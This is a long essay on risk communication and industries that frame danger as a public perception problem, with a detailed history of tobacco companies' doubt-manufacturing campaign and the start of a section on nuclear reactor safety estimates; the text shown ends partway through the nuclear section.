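# When industries treat risk as a public perception problem, and what that does to trust: tobacco, nuclear power, GM food, social media and AI

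## What it means to call a risk a perception problem

Companies whose products worry people often answer that the problem is how the public sees the risk, and that the risk itself is unproven, small or under control. Tobacco companies gave this answer, and promoters of nuclear power, makers of genetically modified food, social media companies and, most recently, AI developers have since given versions of it. The answer has been far more accurate for some of these industries than for others. Judging it in any one case requires a few distinctions, most of which come from research on risk perception and risk communication.

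### Hazard, risk and perceived risk

A *hazard* is a thing that can cause harm. *Risk* is how likely the harm is, combined with how bad it would be. A bottle of bleach is the same hazard on a high shelf as on the floor beside a toddler, but the risk is much greater on the floor. *Perceived risk* is how dangerous people judge something to be, whatever the measured risk, so a parent who has forgotten the bottle on the floor perceives no risk from it.

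The National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989), a report by an American scientific advisory body, makes the same distinction between hazard and risk, in which risk adds to a hazard the probability that the harm will occur. Specialists have never agreed on one wording, and Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), in the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, concluded that a single agreed set of definitions was not realistic and gave seven definitions of risk. They also warned that no measure of risk is the risk itself. For example, an expected number of deaths a year is useful for describing large populations and individual risk, "but not otherwise."

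Someone who says that the public has misjudged a risk needs a measurement of that risk to compare with the public's judgment. Good measurements exist for some risks, such as road deaths. But when the harm takes decades to appear, or the feared disaster is too rare to have left a record, the experts' figure is itself an estimate and may be a poor one.

### Trust and credibility

*Trust* is willingness to rely on an institution to manage a risk or tell the truth about it. *Credibility* is how much people believe a particular statement from a particular source. Weber, Lee and Kosson (2026) make a similar distinction in *Communicating Risk in the Age of Misinformation*, a review of 69 studies. They describe credibility as often a judgment about a message, and trust as an expectation that builds up over a relationship. A person can distrust a chemical company and still believe its notice that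 a tank has leaked, since the company has little reason to invent a leak.

*Tangled Webs of Trust*, a 2024 study of how the public sees risk regulators, separates trust in an institution's competence from trust in its motives. Someone may think a firm's engineers are excellent and still doubt that its managers would disclose bad news.

Most people cannot inspect a reactor or a food additive themselves, so they depend on experts, regulators and companies to do it. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* (2026) concludes from this that when people judge whether a risk is acceptable, they are also judging the people who manage it. A company that responds only with facts about the hazard therefore addresses only part of what worries its critics, even if every fact is correct.

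### The misperception claim

The *misperception claim* is the claim that public concern comes from error, emotion or other people's agitation and not from the hazard. It takes three forms, which companies often combine:

- The harm is not proven.
- The harm is small and people overrate it.
- Journalists, activists or rivals stirred up the alarm.

Saying that a risk is "not proven" is an argument about evidence. In *The science of spin*, Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) catalogued 28 tactics for manufacturing doubt across five cases, including the coal industry, the sugar industry and the maker of the weedkiller atrazine. In all five, the organisations attacked the design of unwelcome studies, and in four they blamed other causes. But Goldberg and Vandenberg chose their cases for the damage those organisations had done, so the catalogue cannot show how often a company that criticises a study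 has a point. Every study has flaws, and "not proven" can be a fair description of the early evidence on almost anything. It becomes harder to defend as studies accumulate, and hardest for a company that cannot name any result that would change its position.

The claim that the public overrates a risk usually rests on a comparison. In *Risk Perception*, an article for the public relations trade, Holmes (1992) quoted Jim Lindheim of the firm Burson-Marsteller as saying that most people in rich countries think they face greater risks than in the past, even though they live longer and catch fewer deadly diseases. The National Research Council had set out the same argument three years earlier, along with a reply to it. The reply was that life-expectancy tables cannot record catastrophes that have not happened yet, and that lives might have lengthened faster without the new hazards. The committee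 thought that more evidence would not end this dispute, because the two sides differ over which risks they most want to avoid and what kind of lives they want to lead. People can be wrong about how small a harm is, but whether it is small enough to accept depends on values, so a public that rejects it has not necessarily misperceived anything.

The "stirred up" form moves attention from the hazard to the people who talk about it. According to the 2018 systematic review *Alcohol industry involvement in policymaking*, drinks companies complain that public health campaigners and policymakers unfairly demonise them. Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues (2023), in *Corporate Political Activity*, sort the arguments of four industries into those about the people in the policy debate, the problem, and the proposed solutions. A complaint about agitators belongs in the first group. Even an accurate complaint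 doesn't show that the hazard is exaggerated, since campaigners with mixed motives can publicise a real danger.

The claim that the public misperceives a risk is sometimes right. In the late 1980s some people feared that mosquitoes could spread AIDS. Experts agreed that this was too improbable to worry about, and the National Research Council cited it as a fear that lasts because nobody can prove the thing impossible. Holmes's own example is Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. Schools took apples off their menus over it, though by his account nobody had died from it, while cars killed tens of thousands of people a year. But the fear about Alar was cancer, and doctors can seldom trace a cancer to a single cause, so a lack of known deaths proves little. Holmes also reports that most scientists thought the danger tiny, which is better evidence.

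For each industry, we can ask whether the claim was true, as far as anyone could tell at the time, and how making it affected trust, regulation and the credibility of later warnings. A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the other. The public relations executive Tom Buckmaster told Holmes that in the 1980s industry put great effort into arguing that the science on acid rain was uncertain, but the public already believed in acid rain and took the argument as a sign that business did not care. Conversely, the National Research Council accepted that a deceptive message may get its author what he wants as long as nobody exposes it.

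### The deficit model

People who make the misperception claim usually propose explaining the science better. This remedy rests on the *deficit model*, the assumption that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge, so that information will win them over. J. H. Fremlin, who wrote a 1985 book on the risks of power production, attributed public worry about energy to "ignorance fed with well-meant misinformation by ill-informed media." His explanation combines the deficit model with the "stirred up" form of the misperception claim.

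Few people have called themselves believers in the deficit model. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, traced the name to a critic, the science-studies scholar Brian Wynne, who used it in a 1988 workshop paper. She also reread the 1985 Royal Society report that critics usually blame for the idea and could find no endorsement of it, although a reader later sent her a passage that seems to lean that way. The label can be unfair to particular people, but the way of thinking it describes is real. Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016), in *The lure of rationality*, offer reasons why it lasts: scientists learn to change their minds when the evidence changes and expect the same of others, few of them study communication, and a single remedy for everyone suits policymakers. Companies have a further reason to favour it, since a leaflet costs less than changing the product.

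People who know more about science tend to view it more favourably, but the link is weak. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a survey of about 149,000 people in 144 countries and found this pattern in every country except Morocco. With other characteristics held constant, people one standard deviation higher in science literacy were only about 0.16 of a standard deviation more positive. The literacy score came from three questions that were not designed to measure it, and it is unclear from the survey whether knowledge improves people's opinion of science or a good opinion makes them want to learn. The attitude questions were general, such as whether scientists' work benefits people like the respondent. The pattern can reverse for particular technologies. Sturgis and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about the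 science of biofuels saw more risk in them. Simis and colleagues think knowledge matters, but in many cases less than trust.

Peter Sandman, a risk communication researcher at Rutgers University, made the objection with a thought experiment that Holmes reports. An expert persuades a roomful of people that broccoli causes more cancer than dioxin, an industrial pollutant. When asked which of the two the government should regulate, they still pick dioxin. Correcting their error didn't change their policy preference, so the error cannot have been its source. Sandman was guessing at the audience's answer, though the public relations professionals he was addressing would probably have guessed the same.

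### How much a statement tells a careful listener

A *reassurance* is a statement that a hazard is absent, small or under control, and a *warning* is a statement that a hazard is real and calls for action. An example with invented numbers can help us think about how much either one should influence a person who cannot check the facts.

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 new products are harmful and 800 are safe. If companies say "safe" about 95% of the safe products and 90% of the harmful ones, they say it about 760 safe products and 180 harmful ones. About 19% of those 940 products are harmful, so a company's reassurance barely changes a listener's initial estimate of 20%.

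If 200 of 1,000 products are harmful, a source that says "safe" for 95% of the safe products but only 20% of the harmful ones will say it about 760 safe products and 40 harmful ones. A listener who knows these rates and hears "safe" can lower their estimate of the chance that a product is harmful from 20% to 5%.

Warnings work the same way. If a listener thinks a product has a 20% chance of being harmful, a warning from a critic who warns about 80% of harmful products and 60% of safe ones raises that estimate to 25%. If the critic warns about only 10% of safe products, the warning raises it to about 67%.

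| Who speaks | Statement | Harmful products it covers (of 200) | Safe products it covers (of 800) | Chance of harm after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that nearly always reassures | "Safe" | 180 | 760 | about 19% |
| Source that reassures selectively | "Safe" | 40 | 760 | 5% |
| Critic who warns about most things | "Harmful" | 160 | 480 | 25% |
| Critic who warns selectively | "Harmful" | 160 | 80 | about 67% |

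This follows from Bayes' theorem. The odds of harm after a statement equal the odds before it, multiplied by how often the source makes the statement when the product is harmful and divided by how often it makes it when the product is safe. For the company that ratio is 90 to 95, so its reassurance barely changes the odds. Four out of five of its reassurances are true, but a listener learns little from them because the company gives them almost as often when the product is harmful as when it is safe.

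How much a message persuades depends on how reliable the listener believes its source to be. The National Research Council noted that many people realise that industry groups tend to produce only the scientific arguments that serve their goals, and that environmental groups do the same. When an industry has that reputation, listeners discount the claims of its honest companies too. The council also said that many people will reject messages from a widely mistrusted source, however accurate they are.

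The same numbers can illustrate how a reputation forms. A listener who cannot tell whether a company is the kind that nearly always reassures or the selective kind might give each a 50% chance. If a product that the company called safe turns out to be safe, the listener learns nothing about the company, because both kinds would have called it safe 95% of the time. If the product turns out to be harmful, the chance that the company is the kind that nearly always reassures rises to about 82%. This is one possible explanation for *trust asymmetry*, the proposition that people lose trust more easily than they gain it. A company can still gain trust in this example by declining to call a harmful product safe, which raises the chance that it is the selective kind to about 89%.

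In practice, listeners do not know such figures, and statements come with more than an assertion. A company that publishes data for others to check gives people a reason to believe it that does not depend on its reputation. Listeners can also compare the claims of parties with competing interests, as judges and elected officials do all the time.

### Why cause is hard to show

This arithmetic is not enough to show that an industry lost trust because it made empty reassurances. Accidents and scandals lower trust whatever a company has said about them, and so does a general loss of faith in institutions. The National Research Council cited polls that showed a sharp fall in Americans' faith in government, business and labour from the mid-1960s, fastest between 1964 and 1975, and connected it with the Vietnam war, the assassinations of national leaders and the Watergate scandal. An industry that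 spent those years reassuring people would have lost some trust even if it had done nothing wrong.

Timing also makes it hard to tell whether reassurance damages trust. Companies reassure most when the public is already alarmed, so reassurance and distrust would tend to rise together even if reassurance did no damage.

Most of the research cannot show whether distrust of a company makes people fear its product or fear of the product makes them distrust the company. Of the 43 quantitative studies that Weber and colleagues reviewed, 33 were surveys taken at a single moment, five were experiments and one followed people over time. A single survey can show that people who distrust a company also think its product dangerous, but not which belief led to the other. A *source experiment*, in which researchers give people the same message under different names, can isolate the effect of the source,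 but it usually measures reactions within minutes, and the disputed claims are about decades. Better evidence for a whole industry is whether trust in it fell after a false reassurance came to light, and whether it fell further than trust in other industries over the same years.

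## Tobacco: lung cancer as a public relations problem, 1953 to today

American cigarette companies told the public for almost half a century that nobody had proved their product harmful. Of the five industries, tobacco had the weakest grounds for blaming public perception. It is also the best documented, because lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of internal papers. Historians can now compare what executives said in public with what their own scientists were telling them.

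### The evidence in 1953

Doctors had linked smoking to lung cancer well before the tobacco companies responded as a group. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* begins its account in 1939, when the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper associating smoking with lung cancer. An article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the association in 1950. By late 1953 researchers had published at least five epidemiological studies, which look for patterns of disease across groups of people. That November, in a report it did not publish, a panel advising the British government concluded that the association was real and that smoking was probably the cause. The same month, Americans read that tar from cigarette smoke had given mice cancer.

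Some journalists were already treating public worry about smoking as the problem. *The Facts about Cigarettes and Your Health* (1950), an article in the popular magazine Coronet, looked for the sources of "scare rumors" and concluded that nobody could say with scientific accuracy whether cigarettes were bad for people, good for them or neither. Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, argued similarly when he broke the industry's silence in late 1953, saying, according to Time, that no one had yet traced lung cancer in any human being directly to tobacco.

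Researchers could show that smokers got lung cancer far more often than non-smokers, but no study could have met Hahn's standard, because comparing groups of people can't show which individual cases smoking caused. Nobody could name a death from Alar for the same reason.

### The Plaza Hotel and the "Frank Statement"

Hahn called the heads of the other large companies to the Plaza Hotel in New York on 15 December 1953. (*Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, a page on Tobacco Tactics, an industry-monitoring website run by University of Bath researchers, puts the meeting a day earlier.) All but one of the major companies sent their chief executives, according to PBS's *A Council of War*; the exception was Liggett & Myers. The executives feared for their industry's survival and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

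Congressman Henry Waxman released Hill & Knowlton's memos four decades later. In the passages quoted here, the firm treated fear of cancer, rather than cancer itself, as the problem to fix. One memo records that the executives wanted a campaign "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature." In another, dated 24 December, the firm's staff called the link to cancer "a serious problem of public relations" and regretted that there was no way to "stop people from being interested in their health." A further paper from the firm's files described the only problem as one of confidence and raised the question of how to free millions of smokers from the "guilty fear" that would arise whenever they lit a cigarette.

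According to Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, John Hill, who ran the firm, advised the companies to call for more research and publicise a scientific controversy instead of issuing a flat denial. He thought the public would see a denial as self-interested.

The result was "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran on 4 January 1954. The usual count is 448 newspapers in 258 cities, with about 43 million readers, more than a quarter of the American population. *The Boy Who Cried Vape* (2024), from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, gives the number as over 330 daily newspapers. In the advertisement, the companies acknowledged that doctors "of professional standing" had run the mouse experiments. They then cited "distinguished authorities" as saying that lung cancer had many possible causes, that there was no agreement among the authorities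 on the cause, that there was no proof smoking was one of the causes, and that the statistics could apply equally well to many other features of modern life.

An archive of industry documents holds the full text under the heading *Jan. 4, 1954*. In it, the companies also wrote that for 300 years critics had blamed tobacco for practically every disease, then dropped the charges one by one for lack of evidence. Readers could infer that the new charge would be dropped too.

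The companies also said that people's health was "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to always cooperate with those who protect public health, and to fund research "into all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. They added, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health."

How misleading this was in January 1954 is still debatable. "Not proven" had some support then. The Los Angeles Times' *Trial Focuses on History of Smoking-Cancer Link* reported that the historian Allan Brandt, testifying for the government half a century later, said doctors worldwide had reached a consensus by the 1950s but acknowledged that "there was a group of skeptics". Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer for the industry, recalled that many of its officials in 1953 expected researchers to disprove the link. The companies later argued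 in court that they meant their pledges when they made them. But the advertisement left out that some of the authorities the companies cited thought the cancer hypothesis might have merit and only wanted more research. The case against the companies rests mainly on the next four decades, when they kept the same position as the evidence grew.

### How the committee kept the question open

Hill & Knowlton ran the research committee from the start. The committee's scientific head was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had once led the American Society for the Control of Cancer, which gave him the kind of reputation the advertisement had promised. The companies chose an advisory board of scientists, and no one on the first board was known to favour the cancer hypothesis. They hired Robert Hockett from the sugar industry's research foundation as Little's deputy. *Sugar Industry Influence on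 the Scientific Agenda* points out that this foundation was 11 years older than the tobacco committee. That complicates the common view, repeated in *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, that tobacco companies created a model which other industries later copied.

The committee then had to fund research without settling the question. In a 1960 court case, Little said it had funded no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. He refused to fund animal experiments on the grounds that they applied only to animals, and the committee sponsored no epidemiology. It therefore excluded every kind of study that could have counted against cigarettes, while its sponsors told the public that they were waiting for the science. In 1955 the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow had asked Little on television what would happen if research found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes.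 Little replied that the committee would announce it immediately and try to remove the substance, but the policy he later described made such a finding unlikely.

Many grants went to respectable work on other subjects. In a 1989 survey of scientists funded by the committee's successor, the Council for Tobacco Research, only one in six said their project had anything to do with understanding smoking and health. The vast majority believed that smoking caused serious and often fatal diseases.

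Meanwhile the companies answered each new finding. A 1957 press release disputed that a known carcinogen in cigarette smoke could cause cancer in smokers. In 1959 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, attacked an article on smoking by the Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health. In another release, from July 1961, the institute gave its position on "Health Scares" and claimed that recent research had weakened the case against smoking (quoted in U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2006).

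In January 1964 the Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. George Weissman, the president of Philip Morris, privately called its report a "propaganda blast", according to *Countering the 1964 U.S. Surgeon General's Report on Smoking* on SourceWatch, a website about corporate lobbying. Nearly two years later the Tobacco Institute was still saying the question was open.

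Tobacco companies did not always disclose their role in reassuring smokers. In 1968 the magazine *True* ran an article sceptical of the cancer link, and cigarette manufacturers mailed out some 450,000 reprints. Newspaper advertisements promoted the article without mentioning that tobacco companies had largely paid for them. The *National Enquirer* then ran "Cigarette Cancer Link Is Bunk" by Charles Golden, a pseudonym of the *True* article's author. A smoker who read both articles could reasonably have thought that more than one independent journalist doubted the evidence.

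In a May 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, told its president that the industry had used a "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years, which consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it." Panzer thought the strategy had worked in the courts and in politics but was failing with the public, who needed something to believe instead. He suggested two alternative explanations, that smokers differ in constitution from nonsmokers and that the diseases linked to smoking have many causes.

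Some historians think the committee was more than a front. In *Public Relations, Science, and Tobacco Harm*, Forster, Bowden and colleagues examined how it reviewed published studies between 1954 and 1964 and judged the work "reasonably comprehensive, responsive, and unbiased." If they are right, the committee's staff knew the literature well, and ignorance of the evidence is a weaker excuse for what its sponsors said in public.

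### What the companies knew

The industry's own scientists were reading the same studies and drawing a different conclusion from the one their employers gave the public.

| Years | In public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Hahn of American Tobacco said there was "no proof of lung cancer in any person traceable to tobacco" | Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, surveyed 78 papers and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm the link with heavy, prolonged smoking |
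| 1957–58 | Weissman of Philip Morris said there was "not one shred of conclusive evidence" | A British American Tobacco scientist met leading researchers in the US and Canada and reported that all but one believed smoking causes lung cancer |
| 1962–63 | Reynolds told a schoolteacher that medical science had been unable to establish a direct causal link with any disease | Alan Rodgman, a Reynolds chemist, called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant" |
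| 1970–71 | Joseph Cullman, chairman of Philip Morris, said on television: "we do not believe that cigarettes are hazardous" | The company's research director wrote that the industry was interested in evidence it believed "denies the allegation" |

Rodgman also wrote in 1962 that Reynolds had kept much of its data on smoke unpublished because it concerned carcinogenic or patentable material.

By the late 1950s, a tobacco company that told customers there was no evidence that smoking caused lung cancer was contradicting its own staff. A chemist's memo does not prove that the chief executive agreed with it, and some executives may still have believed their own advertisements, but they could have asked their scientists.

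### What the strategy bought

Smokers took the early news seriously. According to government figures, consumption fell from about 3,900 cigarettes per adult in 1952 to about 3,500 in 1954. It then recovered, peaked at about 4,300 in 1963 and declined slowly after that. The government's National Health Interview Survey found that 42% of adults smoked in 1965, 33% in 1980 and about 25% in 1990. The figure is now about one in ten.

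Belief that smoking causes lung cancer rose throughout the tobacco companies' campaign, so if they wanted to stop the public from learning about the link, they failed. In January 1954, the month of the "Frank Statement", 41% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. About half said so in 1960, about seven in ten at the end of that decade, and 92% in 1999.

Smokers were slower to accept the danger than these figures suggest. In a study that Reynolds commissioned in 1970, 68% of smokers agreed that moderate smoking was safe or said they didn't know. The psychologist Martin Fishbein told the Federal Trade Commission in 1977 that almost half of smokers had not fully accepted that smoking was dangerous. Cummings (2004), in *Are Smokers Adequately Informed*, found that most people could name the major risks, but many smokers still did not think they were at higher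 risk themselves, and many did not realise that filtered and low-tar cigarettes are no safer. The companies had sold filters since the 1950s as an answer to health worries.

Nobody can say how many people smoked because of the campaign. Nicotine is addictive, the companies advertised heavily, and many smokers would have carried on whatever they believed about cancer. Consumption might have recovered after 1954 without the "Frank Statement". The strategy's benefits to the companies in court and in Congress are easier to see. By the mid-1990s no smoker had collected damages from an American cigarette company. The 1965 law that put the first warning on cigarette packs also stopped states from requiring stronger ones. Lung cancer usually takes decades to appear, so the profits came in long before most of the deaths, and the legal costs came later still.

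In court the companies also argued that they owed sick smokers nothing because smokers had always known the risk. This contradicted their advertisements and their spokesmen, who were telling the public that the danger was unproven.

The companies used the same approach when researchers began to report harm from second-hand smoke. The European Environment Agency describes this as history repeating itself from the 1970s on. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that political pressure, part of what Philip Morris called a "sand in the gears" strategy, delayed the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992.

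### The documents and the courts

In 1994 the heads of the major companies testified to Congress that nobody had proved that smoking causes cancer. Around the same time, a former paralegal leaked thousands of pages of internal documents from Brown & Williamson, one of those companies, and researchers published the first studies of such documents in 1995. State governments also sued to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers, and their lawyers obtained millions more pages.

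The largest settlement, the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, required the biggest companies to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years. The payments stemmed from the medical bills for illnesses caused by smoking. To address the deception, the agreement also required the companies to close the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute, stop misrepresenting the health effects of smoking, and release documents. *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* credits those documents for much of what researchers now know about the industry's inner workings. The companies immediately raised their prices to cover the payments, so smokers paid much of the bill.

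In October 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases. The following February a representative wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the website was not an admission that cigarettes cause illness. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society notes that cigarette companies still deny in court that the evidence applies to the particular smokers who sue them, the argument Hahn made in 1953.

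The federal government had sued a month before the website changed, under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law written with organised crime in mind. In 2000 the court dismissed the government's claims for medical costs, so the government had to prove fraud, not only that the companies' product killed people. The trial lasted nine months. Before it began, Judge Gladys Kessler fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven of its executives had broken an order to preserve documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

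Judge Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had "knowingly and intentionally engaged in a scheme to defraud smokers", in the words of a later opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. She wrote that they had sold a lethal product "with zeal, with deception", as the legal site SCOTUSblog quoted that week.

The penalty was small compared with the finding. The government had sought $280 billion of past profits, but an appeals court ruled that RICO allowed only remedies that would prevent future fraud. Government lawyers later cut their demands to $14.5 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that political appointees ordered the cut. The judge concluded that she could not award even the reduced amount. Sebok (2006), in *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry*, reports that tobacco shares reached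 new highs after the ruling.

The judge ordered the remedies she could. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* banned words such as "light" and "mild" from cigarette brands and told the companies to keep their documents online. It also required them to publish corrective statements on five subjects: the health effects of smoking, addiction, the false promise of low-tar cigarettes, the manipulation of nicotine, and second-hand smoke. These orders did not apply to Liggett, which had broken with the rest of the industry in 1997 by admitting that smoking causes disease.

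The first corrective advertisements did not run until 2017, after eleven years of appeals. The government wanted the statements to open with the fact that a court had found the companies guilty of deceiving the public. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck out that wording because it revealed "nothing about cigarettes" and disclosed only the companies' past conduct. Wigmore's *RICO Decision Against the Tobacco Companies* reprints the final version, which opens by telling readers that a federal court ordered the companies to make the statement. The text that follows is mostly about disease, death and addiction, not the deception that led to the order.

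The tobacco companies ran the court-ordered corrective statements on television and in newspapers in 2017 and 2018, and later on their websites and cigarette packs. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, shops had to display them from October 2023 to June 2025.

Individual smokers have had more success in court since the documents came out. Plaintiffs won 31 of the 75 cases that reached a verdict between 1995 and 2005, although only seven had collected any money by then. The suits continue, and Crisco (2026) reports two verdicts from September 2026. One was for $50 million against Philip Morris over a smoker's death from cancer. In the other, a Chicago jury held Philip Morris responsible for two smokers' diseases but cleared Reynolds.

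### Regulation

For most of the twentieth century, no American agency had general power over cigarettes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed that power in 1996. The law defines a drug partly by what its maker intends it to do, so the agency had to show, from the companies' own documents, that they intended nicotine to act on the body. David Kessler, who led the FDA at the time, described its review of those documents in his *Written Direct Testimony* (2004) in the racketeering case. The Supreme Court rejected the FDA's claim in 2000 because Congress had never given the agency authority over tobacco.

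Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009. Campaigners had been using the racketeering judgment to press for such a law. Within days of the ruling, Corr (2006) argued in *Court Ruling Puts Responsibility on Elected Officials To Rein In Tobacco Racketeers* that it was now up to the president and Congress to act. In the findings that open the act, Congress cited the more than 400,000 Americans who died from tobacco each year and Judge Kessler's conclusions about nicotine and marketing to young people.

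The act's general powers over ingredients and sales would make sense for any product that killed so many people, but one rule directly addresses the industry's deception. A company that wants to advertise a tobacco product as less harmful must first satisfy the FDA that the claim is true. Philip Morris supported the act, though its main rivals opposed it, so the scandal had not shut the industry out of American lawmaking.

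Most of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty in force since 2005, concerns taxes, warnings and smoke-free places. These measures respond to a death toll that *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) puts at over 8 million a year worldwide. Article 5.3 also obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests, which in practice means meeting the companies only when necessary and in the open.

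Governments once worked with the industry on voluntary codes. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* credits the industry's internal documents with ending that approach. A 1989 planning paper for a large British company, for example, showed that the companies knew voluntary agreements did not work and promoted them to head off binding rules and gain access to ministers. In 2000, an inquiry for the World Health Organization found from the industry's files that companies had also worked against the organisation through supposedly independent groups and experts. Tobacco companies were excluded from health policy because of how they had used their access to it, since many other products kill people without their makers being excluded. The United States signed the WHO's tobacco control treaty in 2004 but has never ratified it.

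### Trust in tobacco companies

Truth Initiative's *Seeing through Big Tobacco's Spin* reports two American surveys from 2019, in which 61% of adults and 69% of people aged 15 to 28 said it was false that tobacco companies are honest about the health effects of their products. Even among young people who smoked, just under 30% thought the companies were honest. The report also found that 92% of young people believed vaping companies lie about harm, but this figure needs more care because three of the four possible answers to that question were degrees of agreement.

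Truth Initiative, an anti-smoking organisation created by the 1998 settlement, drew the younger group from a panel it uses to evaluate its own campaigns against the industry. Those campaigns may have caused some of the group's distrust. There are also no comparable surveys from the 1950s, so these surveys cannot show how far trust fell or when.

The companies' late admission that smoking causes cancer did not quickly restore trust. In a 2001 poll, nearly 60% of smokers agreed that cigarette companies still did not believe smoking could cause cancer, although Philip Morris had changed its website two years before. The distrust now extends to newer products. In the 2019 surveys, 59% of adults and 65% of young people rejected the idea that tobacco companies were helping to solve the smoking problem by making products such as e-cigarettes. Opinions of the e-cigarette brand JUUL worsened when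 people learned that Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, owned part of it. This distrust could harm smokers if they don't believe a company whose product really is less dangerous. Researchers have since run experiments on whether people believe tobacco companies when they tell the truth.

But distrust has not stopped people from buying. In 2020, a year after most young Americans called the companies dishonest, about one in five high school students used e-cigarettes.

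## Nuclear power: reassurance, accidents and the Yucca Mountain advertisements, 1970s to today

Tobacco companies denied a danger that their own chemists had accepted. Promoters of nuclear power had a better case. They eventually admitted that a reactor accident could kill people, but argued that the chance was much smaller than the public imagined. The record since then supports them on deaths per unit of electricity. Estimates that include Chernobyl and Fukushima put nuclear power close to wind and solar, and hundreds of times below coal.

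In the early 1970s, American companies had only recently begun to run large reactors, so anyone who wanted to say how dangerous the reactors were had to calculate the risk of accidents that had never happened.

### Asking the public to trust the experts

Until 1975 a single American agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then took over regulation. According to the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), Thomas Wellock of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sums up the Atomic Energy Commission's message to the public as "trust the experts." The Atomic Energy Commission ran one-way education campaigns about how safe reactors were. When critics objected to a reactor near Detroit and licensing became more public, the industry welcomed the hearings because it expected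 more information to reassure people.

In the mid-1960s the agency's own safety advisers concluded that if the core of one of the new, larger plants melted, radioactivity could escape the containment, the structure meant to hold it in. The agency had to admit that a disaster was possible, though unlikely, and public trust fell as critics spread the news. The historian Spencer Weart told the same workshop that public anger over fallout from nuclear weapons, and the government's secrecy in the 1950s, had already turned many people against the agency.

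Wellock calls what came next "trust the numbers."

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how likely a serious reactor accident was and how much harm it would do. The agency wanted the estimate partly because Congress had to decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, a law on liability for nuclear accidents. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, calls the task "mind-boggling" because a modern reactor has thousands of safety components. The study took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

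The team broke each imaginable accident into steps, estimated how often each step would go wrong, and multiplied the estimates. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a large pipe breaks once in every 1,000 years of running a reactor, the emergency cooling fails in one of every 100 breaks, and the containment fails in one of every 100 meltdowns. A major release of radioactivity would then happen once in 10 million years. But this multiplication assumes that the failures are independent. If one pipe break in ten comes from an earthquake that also wrecks the cooling and the containment, a major release would happen about once in 10,000 years, a thousand times as often.

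The summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study*, published in October 1975, compared reactors with dangers that people already lived with. It put an American's yearly chance of dying at 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles, 1 in 100,000 from air travel, 1 in 2 million from lightning and 1 in 5 billion from accidents at 100 nuclear plants. It estimated that fires, explosions, dam failures and other non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear accidents to kill large numbers of people. On a chart of natural disasters, the line for 100 nuclear plants ran close to the line for meteorites.

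In the summary, the team also declined to say whether the risk was acceptable, because it thought a broader part of society should decide. According to a footnote, the charts counted only people who would die soon after an accident. They left out later cancer deaths, much of what people feared about radiation, because nobody had comparable figures for other kinds of disaster.

The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no duty to promote nuclear power, but it did so in its press release about the study. It called the study "a soundly based and impressive work", repeated the most favourable comparisons and said that the team had carefully considered more than 1,800 pages of comments.

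Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the commission with misgivings, particularly about the study's summary, and in 1977 the commission set up a review group under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method and considered the study a substantial advance on earlier attempts. But they called the summary "a poor description of the contents of the report" and thought it played down both the consequences of an accident and the uncertainty of the estimates. They also found that, contrary to the press release, the study team had ignored or evaded some of its critics' good points. Lewis told the commission that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks.

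The review group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was confident that the margins of error were much too narrow. They were too narrow partly because the study team had too little data and could not put numbers on failures with a common cause, like the earthquake in the example above.

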